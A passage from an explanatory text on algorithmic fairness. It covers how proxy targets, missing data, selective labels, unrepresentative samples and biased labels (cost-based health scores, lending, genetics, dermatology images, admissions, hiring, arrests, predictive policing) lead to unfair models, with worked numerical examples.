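All three models did reasonably well at finding patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The change has a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to save money, since the patients it selects would account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. The 26.7% share is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the hospital computes the scores.

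Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions, the figure would have been 29.2%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on a national dataset more than seventy times as large, with 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that reduction is to be expected, because they added health to the target and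 then judged the new score by chronic conditions. The reduction also doesn't show that patients' care improved.

### Testing a target

Need, like creditworthiness, is a construct, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it. Measuring even a simple construct like monthly income requires assumptions. In their example, Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling month. Someone who was paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

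Social scientists have standard ways to look for such mismatches. One is to check predictive validity, which a measure has if it predicts other things that ought to go with the construct. A score for medical need, for instance, should predict poor laboratory results. Jacobs and Wallach read the findings of Obermeyer and colleagues as evidence against the cost score's predictive validity. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, say instead that the score would have passed a conventional check. The result depends on which patients the check compares. Across all patients, cost tends to rise with illness, and a model trained on cost finds many of the sickest people. The fault appears only when the check compares Black and White patients with the same score.

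Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't pick up things it isn't supposed to measure. A questionnaire about depression, for example, shouldn't mainly detect anxiety. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this into a statistical test for models. The developer lists one or more acceptable outcomes and an unacceptable one, such as race. The model should have a higher average loss on the unacceptable outcome than on every acceptable one:

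E[L_race] > E[L_j] for every acceptable outcome j

To compare the outcomes, Coston converts the model's score into a separate probability for each one, then computes each person's loss on each outcome. When several outcomes are acceptable, the test ranks each person's losses and checks whether the unacceptable outcome ranks worse than chance would explain. If it does, the model passes. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

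Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any of the three acceptable outcomes for 91% of students. A second model, trained to conceal race in its internal representation, also failed.

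These results on race are weaker evidence than they seem, because 93% of the students were White. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would not pass either. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep base rates from distorting the comparison, but that doesn't remove this difference.

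Another of Coston's figures is more convincing, because base rates don't affect it. When one White and one non-White student are picked at random, the original model gives the White student the higher score about 89% of the time. When one student with above-median first-year grades and one without are picked, it gives the student with the better grades the higher score only about 63% of the time. The model therefore separates students by race better than by the grades it was trained to predict. For the second model, it is harder to tell whether the test detected race or only the small number of non-White students.

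Testing whether the score correlated with race would probably have missed the problem at the hospital. On average, Black patients scored at the 52nd percentile and White patients at the 50th, so the score alone is a poor guide to a patient's race. Black patients were much sicker and should have scored much higher. The score wrongly reflected access to care, which developers can test for only if they think of it and have a way to measure it.

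Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, using re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. COMPAS failed the test for age and, narrowly, for race. Coston points out that even a pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime, because arrests also depend on policing.

### What the programme is for

Adebamowo and colleagues object that validity tests can show whether a measure captures a construct, but not whether the construct is the right one to pursue. The care management programme has several possible aims. Avoidable cost is a reasonable target if the hospital wants to reduce spending, but chronic conditions are a better one if it wants to help the sickest patients. Tests can show how well each target serves its aim, but someone still has to choose between the aims, and that choice affects how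 many Black patients get help.

None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, which may be wrong if extra appointments can't help some very sick people. To find out, health systems would need to estimate how patients fare with and without the programme.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because the records usually include only those that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors at the hospital missed more illness in Black patients, the real gap was larger than 26.3%. Patients' own reports are sometimes a better target. Adebamowo and colleagues cite a study of a model trained to predict patients' reported knee pain from X-rays. The model's measure of severity accounted for more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

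### Evidence beyond one hospital

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm in insured patients at one hospital system. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that the algorithm had the same problem nationally. Cost was also a common prediction target for algorithms of this type. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used ones by how well they predicted cost. It is reasonable to suspect that the others had similar biases, but Obermeyer and colleagues didn't measure them. The size of any such bias would depend on how unequal spending was among the patients each algorithm scored.

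Later research found unequal spending well beyond one hospital. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed national survey data on about 20,000 American adults in each of 2009 and 2016. After adjustment for age, sex, region, marriage and family poverty, White adults' average spending was 1.9 times that of Black adults in 2009 and 2.1 times in 2016, using a type of average that limits the influence of very large bills.

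Ou and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap could be explained by income, education, employment, insurance, health behaviours and health itself. Most of the difference between White and Black adults remained unexplained, and in 2016 the unexplained part still amounted to a ratio of about 1.8. Differences in insurance contributed almost nothing to that comparison, which fits with the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found among insured patients. The disparity between White and Hispanic adults was larger, at 3.4 times in 2016, and differences in insurance did contribute to it. A model that predicts cost might therefore underestimate the needs of Hispanic patients partly because many of them have had no insurance.

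These ratios can't predict how biased a particular algorithm will be, because Ou and colleagues studied spending and did not test any model. Their average also gives less weight to the largest bills, while care management programmes look for the patients who have them. To find out whether cost is a fair target for its own patients, a health system would have to compare the health of people from different groups who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

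## Who is missing from the data, and why

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had data on every patient it scored, because all of them had insurance and a primary care doctor there. A sick person with neither would not have been scored or included in the data.

Most training data have gaps of this kind because of how organisations collect the data. Ntoutsi and colleagues point out that many large datasets are by-products of activities with other goals, and lack the rigour of a statistical study. A bank keeps records to collect its debts, and a clinic keeps them to treat and bill its patients, so both have records only of people they dealt with. If discrimination kept some people away from the bank or clinic, those people are missing from its records, and historical bias has caused representation bias.

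### How exclusion becomes absence

A person's repayments appear in a lender's data only if they have a bank within reach and documents it accepts, they apply for a loan, the lender approves it, and whoever prepares the data keeps their record. Members of a group can drop out at each of these steps.

People without a bank account have no transactions for a lender to examine. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), which deals with African borrowers with little or no credit history, notes that having an account depends partly on where banks put branches and agents and on systems for checking identity.

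Some people are missing from the data because they choose not to apply or take part. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) cites research showing that applicants may choose firms according to their chances of success, so a firm with a reputation for rejecting a group may stop getting applications from its members. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) traces some communities' mistrust of medical research to past abuses. In the Tuskegee study, for example, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. A research project that now welcomes everyone may still get few volunteers from those communities.

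Lending decisions also leave people out of the data, because lenders observe repayment only for the loans they make. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) sorted mortgage applicants into clusters with similar finances. In one cluster, where loans came to only about 43% of the home's value, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White ones. Applicants within a cluster can still differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove discrimination. Whatever its cause, lenders can observe repayment for at most about 55 of every 100 Black applicants in this cluster, compared with 80 of every 100 White applicants. The difference between groups can also be small. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses consumer lending data in which people from disadvantaged regions made 21.7%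 of applications and received 19.7% of the funded loans.

Small disparities at each step toward getting a loan multiply. Suppose members of a group are 80% as likely as other people to have a bank account, 80% as likely to apply if they have one, and 70% as likely to be approved if they apply. They are then about 45% as likely to end up in the repayment data, and a group that makes up 10% of the population supplies less than 5% of the records. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that past discrimination can also leave borrowers with noisy or incomplete credit histories, which makes predictions about them less certain.

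### Absence without discrimination

A group can also be scarce in the data because it is small or because someone sampled badly. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a researcher who posts a survey only to addresses near the centre of Chicago and so misses the rest of the city. Even with randomly chosen addresses, the people who reply may be unrepresentative. In another of their examples, a survey asks whether people like answering surveys, and only 10% reply, of whom 99% say yes.

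These causes can produce similar shortages, but better sampling affects them differently. In a town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority, a random sample of 1,000 adults will include about 100 minority members. If that is too few, the researcher can recruit more of them, up to all 1,000. If the shortage instead arose because the researcher surveyed only the town centre, sampling the whole town fixes it.

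Now suppose the data come from the town's only bank, which over the years accepted 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority. It has 7,200 majority customers and 200 minority customers, so a random sample of 1,000 customers would include about 27 from the minority. The sampling is sound, and even a table of every customer would include only 200 minority members. Those 200 are also unlikely to be typical of the minority, since the bank chose to accept them.

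The causes also combine. A survey of teenage drug use conducted only in high schools will miss teenagers who have dropped out, which is a sampling fault. If schools drove out more pupils from one group, the survey will miss more of that group.

### Outcomes that a lender never sees

A refused applicant appears in the lender's files with an income and an address, but the entry for repayment is empty. This problem, called selective labels, is common wherever organisations screen people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other instances in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

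Lending data can lack repayment outcomes for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that the lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans. Nobody knows whether the people who submitted the other 86% of applications would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses a study of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Of those 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted.

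An invented example shows why the files can't reveal whether the lender was prejudiced. A hundred members of a group apply for loans. The lender approves 20 of them, and 16 repay. Two different worlds could produce this result:

| | Approved | Approved and repaid | Refused | Refused but would have repaid | Would repay, out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced lender | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 | 80 |
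| Lender who judged risk well | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 32 |

The prejudiced lender turned away people who were just as reliable as those it approved, while the other lender mostly turned away people who would have defaulted. The two worlds differ only in the last two columns, which neither lender can fill in. The two lenders' files would still be identical if a thousand times as many people applied in the same proportions.

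Mansouri shows that missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. Suppose outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, and half of those outcomes are 0 and half are 1. A model that always predicts 0 and a model that always predicts 1 are each wrong half the time on the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the whole population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all 1, the figures are reversed.

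An earlier lender's prejudice affects whose outcomes a model can learn from. If the lender refused everyone from one neighbourhood, the data contain no repayments from there, and the model has to extrapolate from people who live elsewhere. If the lender approved only exceptional members of a group, the data will overstate the group's repayment rate. Lee and colleagues warned of the opposite error, in which a model overstates a group's risk. Either error can occur, depending on how the lender chose whom to approve.

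Simple ways of filling the gap rely on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. A developer who trains a model only on approved applicants assumes that similar applicants the lender refused would have repaid at the same rate. In the example, this assumption gives a repayment rate of 80%, which is right only if the lender was prejudiced. Counting every refusal as a default gives 16%, which is wrong in both worlds. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions don't guarantee fair decisions.

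Test data can leave people out, just as training data can. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that evaluating lending algorithms only on approved applicants gave researchers a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants.

Mansouri's approach is to state the assumption openly and work out what follows from it. Among people with the same recorded features, the odds of repayment for those whom the lender refused must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for those it approved:

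(1/Γ) × odds(approved) ≤ odds(refused) ≤ Γ × odds(approved)

In the example, 16 approved applicants repaid and 4 did not, so their odds of repayment are 4. If Γ is 2, the odds for the refused applicants are between 2 and 8, so between 67% and 89% of them would have repaid. The repayment rate for all 100 applicants is then between about 69% and 87%. This rules out the case where the lender judged risk well, because the odds for refused applicants are then 0.25 and Γ would have to be at least 16. But nobody can tell from the files whether 2 or 16 is the right limit. Someone has to choose it based on what they know about how the lender made its decisions, or find out what happened to some of the refused applicants.

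Statisticians sometimes handle missing outcomes with a shadow variable. It is recorded for everyone and helps predict the outcome but, once the outcome and the other features are known, is unrelated to whether the outcome was observed. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in the German bank's data or in a second, much larger application. The reason applies to lending in general. Lenders also try to predict repayment, so they have probably used any recorded characteristic that helps predict it to decide whom to approve.

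### Measuring who is missing

Shahbazi and colleagues describe two ways to measure whether a dataset has enough of each group. The representation rate compares the sizes of groups. A dataset has a representation rate of τ if, for every pair of groups i and j,

nᵢ / nⱼ ≥ τ

where nᵢ is the number of records from group i. Coverage is the number of records that match a group, whatever the size of the others. Someone sets a threshold k, and a group with at least k records counts as covered. (The survey's formal definition asks for more than k, but its worked example treats k as enough.)

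That example has 1,000 records of men and women, with women in the minority. If w is the number of women, a representation rate of 0.8 requires w / (1,000 − w) ≥ 0.8, so the dataset needs at least 445 women. A coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100 women. A table of 150 women and 850 men therefore passes the coverage test, but its representation rate is about 0.18.

Shahbazi and colleagues consider the representation rate a stronger guarantee than coverage, and harder to achieve. It is stronger in their example, but a table of ten women and ten men has a perfect rate of 1 even though it has too few of either. The representation rate can also conflict with accurate sampling. A sample that matches the US population, with 7% of Asian descent and 75% White, has a rate of at most about 0.09. Coverage avoids this conflict, because a random sample of about 1,430 Americans should include around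 100 people of Asian descent.

Choosing k, the minimum number of records a group needs to count as covered, is difficult. Shahbazi and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 30 records per group, or between 20 and 50 for each minority, but say the right number depends on the application. For example, 30 patients would be far too few to learn about a complication that affects one in a hundred.

Neither measure accounts for whether the label is known. A bank with files on 445 women and 555 men passes both tests, even if it refused loans to 400 of the women and has repayment records for only the other 45. Counting only the rows with a known outcome would reveal the shortage of women.

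### How combining attributes empties the cells

A dataset can include many women and many Black people but hardly any Black women. Shahbazi and colleagues therefore define subgroups by combinations of attributes. Their simplified version of the UCI Adult data has two sexes, four races and two marital statuses, which makes 16 full combinations. If 1,000 records were spread evenly across these, each combination would have 62 or 63, so none would reach a threshold of 100.

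Real records are spread less evenly across groups. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans would include about 70 people of Asian descent, about 35 of them women. If a third of those women were single, there would be about 12 single Asian women, or two or three in each of five age bands.

Some combinations of traits are missing from a dataset because no such people exist. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of pregnant men, which a person has to tell the software to ignore. Other combinations can be missing because of discrimination. If a firm once hired Black men for its factory and White women for its offices, its staff records might include many Black people and many women but no Black women. Checking race and sex separately would miss this gap.

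When a group has few members in the data, it is also hard to find out whether a model treats them unfairly. If a model is wrong about 20% of a group, a test on 445 members will typically miss the true figure by about two percentage points, but a test on 12 members will typically miss it by about twelve. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard fairness measures often flag differences in small intersectional groups that are essentially noise, while fixed thresholds miss real differences in larger groups. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest difference that a test could detect for a group of a given size. Smaller differences fall in a "no-power zone", where the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis that the model is fair. If an auditor finds no significant unfairness towards a group of 12, the reason may only be that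 the group is too small for the test to detect it.

### Ancestry in genetic studies

Genetics has unusually good figures on who is missing. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease or trait, and public databases track the participants' ancestry. Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026) report in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* that 90.53% of participants were of European ancestry as of mid-2025. Corpas and colleagues estimate that people of European descent also make up over 63% of the people in the leading database on genes and drugs, about 46 percentage points more than their share of the world's population.

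The figure for genome-wide studies varies a good deal. Corpas and colleagues give 86.5% for 2023 and 94.48% for September 2024. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, which tracks these studies on its website, reports a rise from 89.31% in March 2020 to 95.67% in a later, undated update.

These figures don't form a reliable trend, partly because the databases count a person again in every study that uses their DNA. In 2021 the Oxford website showed about 3.7 billion participants in the United Kingdom, which has 67 million people. Much of this repetition comes from UK Biobank, a large collection of British volunteers' DNA and health records. It includes about 425,000 people labelled White British and about 35,000 non-Europeans, whom researchers regularly leave out. If ten studies used only the White British volunteers and an eleventh used both groups, the count would be more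 than 99% European, although non-Europeans make up almost 8% of the two groups combined. The European share can therefore rise even as the number of people from other backgrounds grows.

Genetics researchers have a statistical reason for leaving people out. Ancestry groups differ in many genetic variants and often in living conditions, so a variant can appear to cause a disease only because it is common in a group that gets the disease for other reasons. But researchers can adjust for this. *Pan-UK Biobank genome-wide association analyses* (2025) covered several ancestry groups across 7,266 traits and used data from more of the biobank's volunteers than earlier analyses had.

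Reanalysing existing data can't add people who were never recruited. An estimated 72% of participants in genetic studies come from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. In 2023, only 0.47% were labelled African, not counting African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* set out to cover several ancestries, but it still had far more data on Europeans. It had four European datasets of about 320,000 to 500,000 people each. Its largest African-ancestry dataset, from American veterans, had about 119,000 people, and the other five had fewer than 7,000 each.

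All three causes of absence contribute to this shortage, but the published counts don't show how much each contributes. One is mistrust after past abuses, which is a legacy of discrimination. Another is that Britain is mostly White, so a fair sample of its population would be too, but that sample becomes a poor one when researchers use it to study everyone else. Researchers also chose to leave out people whose DNA they already had.

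Genetic risk scores can be less accurate for groups that are scarce in the data, but the number of people from a group doesn't by itself predict how much less accurate. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of risk scores for heart disease. When comparing a person who had the disease with one who didn't, the scores gave the higher risk to the person with the disease 77% of the time for White Europeans, 74% for South Asians and 66% for people of African ancestry. South Asians are also scarce in the data, yet the scores were almost as accurate for them as for White Europeans. African genomes have on average about a million more variants than others, so a model probably needs more examples to learn from them.

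### Skin tone in medical images

Dermatology reviews agree that dark skin is scarce in the images used to train diagnostic models, but how scarce is much less certain. Doctors commonly classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, reports that many freely accessible collections consist largely of types I to III. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* notes that widely used collections also lack standardised labels for skin tone. Without them, nobody can calculate the representation rate or coverage of patients with dark skin.

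The shortage is slow to change because researchers keep using the same images. According to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, image collections released before 2020 were still the main benchmarks in nearly all studies published between 2020 and 2025. Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, concludes that diagnostic AI works less well on skin types IV to VI, but found only eight relevant papers.

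The causes are also unclear. Melanoma is less common in people with dark skin, so even a representative collection would have few examples. Patients also have to reach a specialist before anyone takes a picture, so unequal access to care could reduce the number further. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination with a magnifying instrument, finds that studies of darker skin are generally small, cover only part of the range of darker skin tones, and rarely report accuracy by skin type. This makes it hard to tell whether apparent differences in accuracy come from pigmentation, the kinds of lesion, the equipment or how patients were selected.

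### Where photographs come from

ImageNet, the collection in Suresh and Guttag's example, took a disproportionate share of its pictures from the United States and only 1% from China. It dates from 2009, and developers now train image models on far larger sets of captioned pictures from the web. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied the English captions in three of these sets, Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, and used a language model to identify the country from any place named in the caption.

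The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images that could be matched to a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The number of images from a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In Re-LAION, it correlated much more weakly with population (0.26) and the number of internet users (0.34).

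More than half the captions named no place, so these percentages describe only the rest. They would be misleading if, for example, Americans mentioned their location less often than tourists in Kenya did. A different method supports the finding for Africa. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 4.2 million photographs with location data, posted on Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Only 1.6% were from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

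South America made up 4.2% of the Flickr photographs, more than twice its share in the English captions. Language probably explains some of the difference, because Basu and colleagues found that South America accounted for 26.4% of the images they could place from Spanish captions. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore discards many pictures of South America that are already on the web. Including other languages would reduce this sampling fault, but would help less with places that few people photograph or post pictures of in any language.

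More images of a country don't always mean more variety. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the number of images of a country and how varied they were (0.54 in Re-LAION). Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. A coverage threshold would count all of these similar images towards Norway's total.

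## Labels made by past decisions

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it knows whom it approved. A developer who wants a label for every applicant can therefore use the lender's decision to approve or refuse as the target variable. If the lender refused reliable people from one group, a model that predicts its decisions well will reject such people too. The model will also do well in tests, because the test labels come from the same lender.

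### An admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, studied how the selection panel graded applicants and wrote a program to do the same. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. The program was meant to save work, and the school also hoped it would be more consistent than people. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

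The program was designed to predict the panel's opinion of applicants, not how well they would later do in their exams or as doctors. The panel had favoured men and people with European-sounding names, so the program did too. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias to the system. Because the panel's grades were already biased, the program's high correlation with them was not evidence of fairness.

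Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program in November 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking an administrator to change the sex and ethnicity on an application. Low scores were better, and the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would earn an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which would mean rejection. The administrator said that the program penalised ethnicity much more heavily than sex. Nothing else on the form had changed, so sex and ethnicity must have caused the difference, though one application doesn't show how many people lost an interview. Nobody could have run such a controlled test on the human panel, because its members would have remembered the form.

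Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. On 29 February 1988, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures.

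St George's may not have been unusual. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and Lowry and Macpherson wondered what was happening elsewhere. But nobody recorded applicants' ethnicity, so we can't tell from these percentages which school treated non-European applicants worse.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters article based on five anonymous sources, that a team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

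By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the particular terms it had found, but had no guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

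Dastin does not report what outcome the models learned to predict, so the penalty for the word "women's" could have come from biased hiring decisions, from the small number of women who applied, or from both. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 equally qualified women had applied, and the company had hired 10% of each group. A model trained to predict hiring would probably not learn to penalise the word, because women were hired as often as men. If the company had hired only 5% of the women, the model would learn a penalty, which would be label bias. But a model that scored résumés by their similarity to those of past recruits could penalise the word even with equal hiring rates, since only 10 of the 110 recruits would be women. More applications from women would help with that problem, but not with prejudiced hiring.

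It is also unclear how much the tool affected anyone. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### Arrests as a measure of offending

Courts that use risk scores want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the label is usually whether police arrested the person again. To find out how well arrests track offending, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on the police, and for violent crime they can ask victims.

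*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compares American arrest figures with a national survey in which people describe crimes against them, including crimes they never reported to the police. The table shows the results for rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

| | Share of US residents | Share of offenders, according to victims | Share of people arrested |
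|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.4% | 43.8% | 38.7% |
| Black | 12.5% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 15.5% | 21.4% |

Black people made up almost exactly the same share of arrests as of offenders described by victims, and the difference for White people was not statistically significant. Hispanic people made up a significantly larger share of arrests than of offenders, which may be partly because victims don't always know whether an attacker is Hispanic.

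Even when the totals agree, some offenders can be more likely to be arrested than others. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for rape (27% against 25%).

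Most of the gap came from differences between places. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89% of the offenders in Memphis and 57% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders more.

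Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates were lower where more of the offenders were Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black people, who are the victims in most violent crimes by Black offenders. Or residents who distrust the police, partly because of past over-policing, may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out crimes the police never heard about and don't show which arrests were wrongful.

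Beck's figures may show the same pattern. Black people made up 35.9% of serious violent offenders according to victims, 42.8% in incidents reported to the police, and 36.1% of arrests. These differences are not statistically significant, but they show how a higher chance of being reported and a lower chance of being arrested could cancel out.

Differences between places affect a risk score even if the national totals agree. Two people with similar records, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, might each later commit an assault that the police record. If the arrest rates above apply to them, the one in Nashville is about twice as likely to be labeled "re-arrested". A model that can use location will rate people in Nashville as more dangerous. It will also underestimate the risk from rapists everywhere, because police arrest so few of them.

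The bias can be in the opposite direction for offences that police actively look for. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Arrest labels can therefore understate a group's offending for one kind of offence and overstate it for another.

### Diagnoses as a measure of disease

A patient gets a diagnosis only after seeing a doctor who recognises the illness. If a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, and doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in group A but 50% of those in group B, the records will show rates of 8% for group A and 5% for group B.

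Suppose a model can identify everyone with the disease from their symptoms, and can also identify which group they belong to. If it is trained on the diagnoses, it will give a sick person in group A a score of 0.8 and an equally sick person in group B a score of 0.5, because those are the chances that a doctor diagnosed them. Although these scores match the records perfectly in both groups, a clinic that follows up everyone who scores above 0.6 will contact every sick person in group A and nobody in group B.

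A hospital can uncover this by testing a sample of people, regardless of whether a doctor suspects they have the disease. This is often easier than finding an independent measure of crime, but it works only if the disease has a test that is equally accurate for both groups.

### Annotators' judgements

Developers get some labels by paying people to judge examples. To train a filter for abusive comments, a company might show each comment to three annotators and use the majority's answer as the label. Annotators who don't know a dialect can mistake friendly remarks for insults. African American English, for example, has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some words that sound hostile to outsiders are affectionate among its speakers.

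Taking a majority vote can make this worse. If each annotator wrongly flags a harmless comment with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least two of the three flag it is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose the error rate p is 20% for comments in a dialect the annotators know and 60% for comments in one they don't. The vote reduces the first error rate to about 10% but raises the second to about 65%. The gap grows from 40 percentage points to 54, and hiring more annotators like these would widen it further. Annotators who speak the second dialect would help because they would lower p for those comments.

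A filter that learns from these labels will tend to hide harmless comments by speakers of the unfamiliar dialect. If the company tests it on other comments labelled by the same annotators, those mistakes will count as correct answers. No laboratory test can settle whether a comment is offensive, as one can for a disease. Annotators can disagree without any of them being careless, so the company has to decide whose judgement the label should represent.

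### How patrols produce their own records

A police force that uses past records to direct patrols also influences its future records, because officers discover crimes only where they go. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave drug crime records from Oakland, California, to the algorithm behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. They found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates (The Markup, 2021). The records included reports that had not led to an arrest as well as those that had, according to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* by HRDAG, the research group behind the study.

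In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's makers objected that they don't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That answers the criticism of the product, but it also concedes that drug crime data can reflect selective enforcement.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with a model of two districts. Each day the force sends an officer to one of them, with a probability equal to that district's share of the recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the records and affects where the officer goes next.

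Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records for A and 40 for B. The police have 100 patrols a day and divide them in proportion to the records. In each district, one patrol in ten finds a crime. On the first day, 60 patrols go to A and find six crimes, and 40 go to B and find four. The records now stand at 66 and 44, so A still has 60% of them and still gets 60 patrols. After ten days the number of records has doubled, to 120 and 80, but A still has 60% of them, although it has only half the crime.

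The result depends on how the force uses its records. The table gives the average outcome for four policies, all starting from 60 and 40 records.

| Policy | A's share of records after 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to records | 60% | 60% |
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 80% | 96% |
| Patrols in proportion, and residents of each district also report five crimes a day | 56% | 52% |
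| Patrols in proportion, with the correction described below | 57% | 52% |

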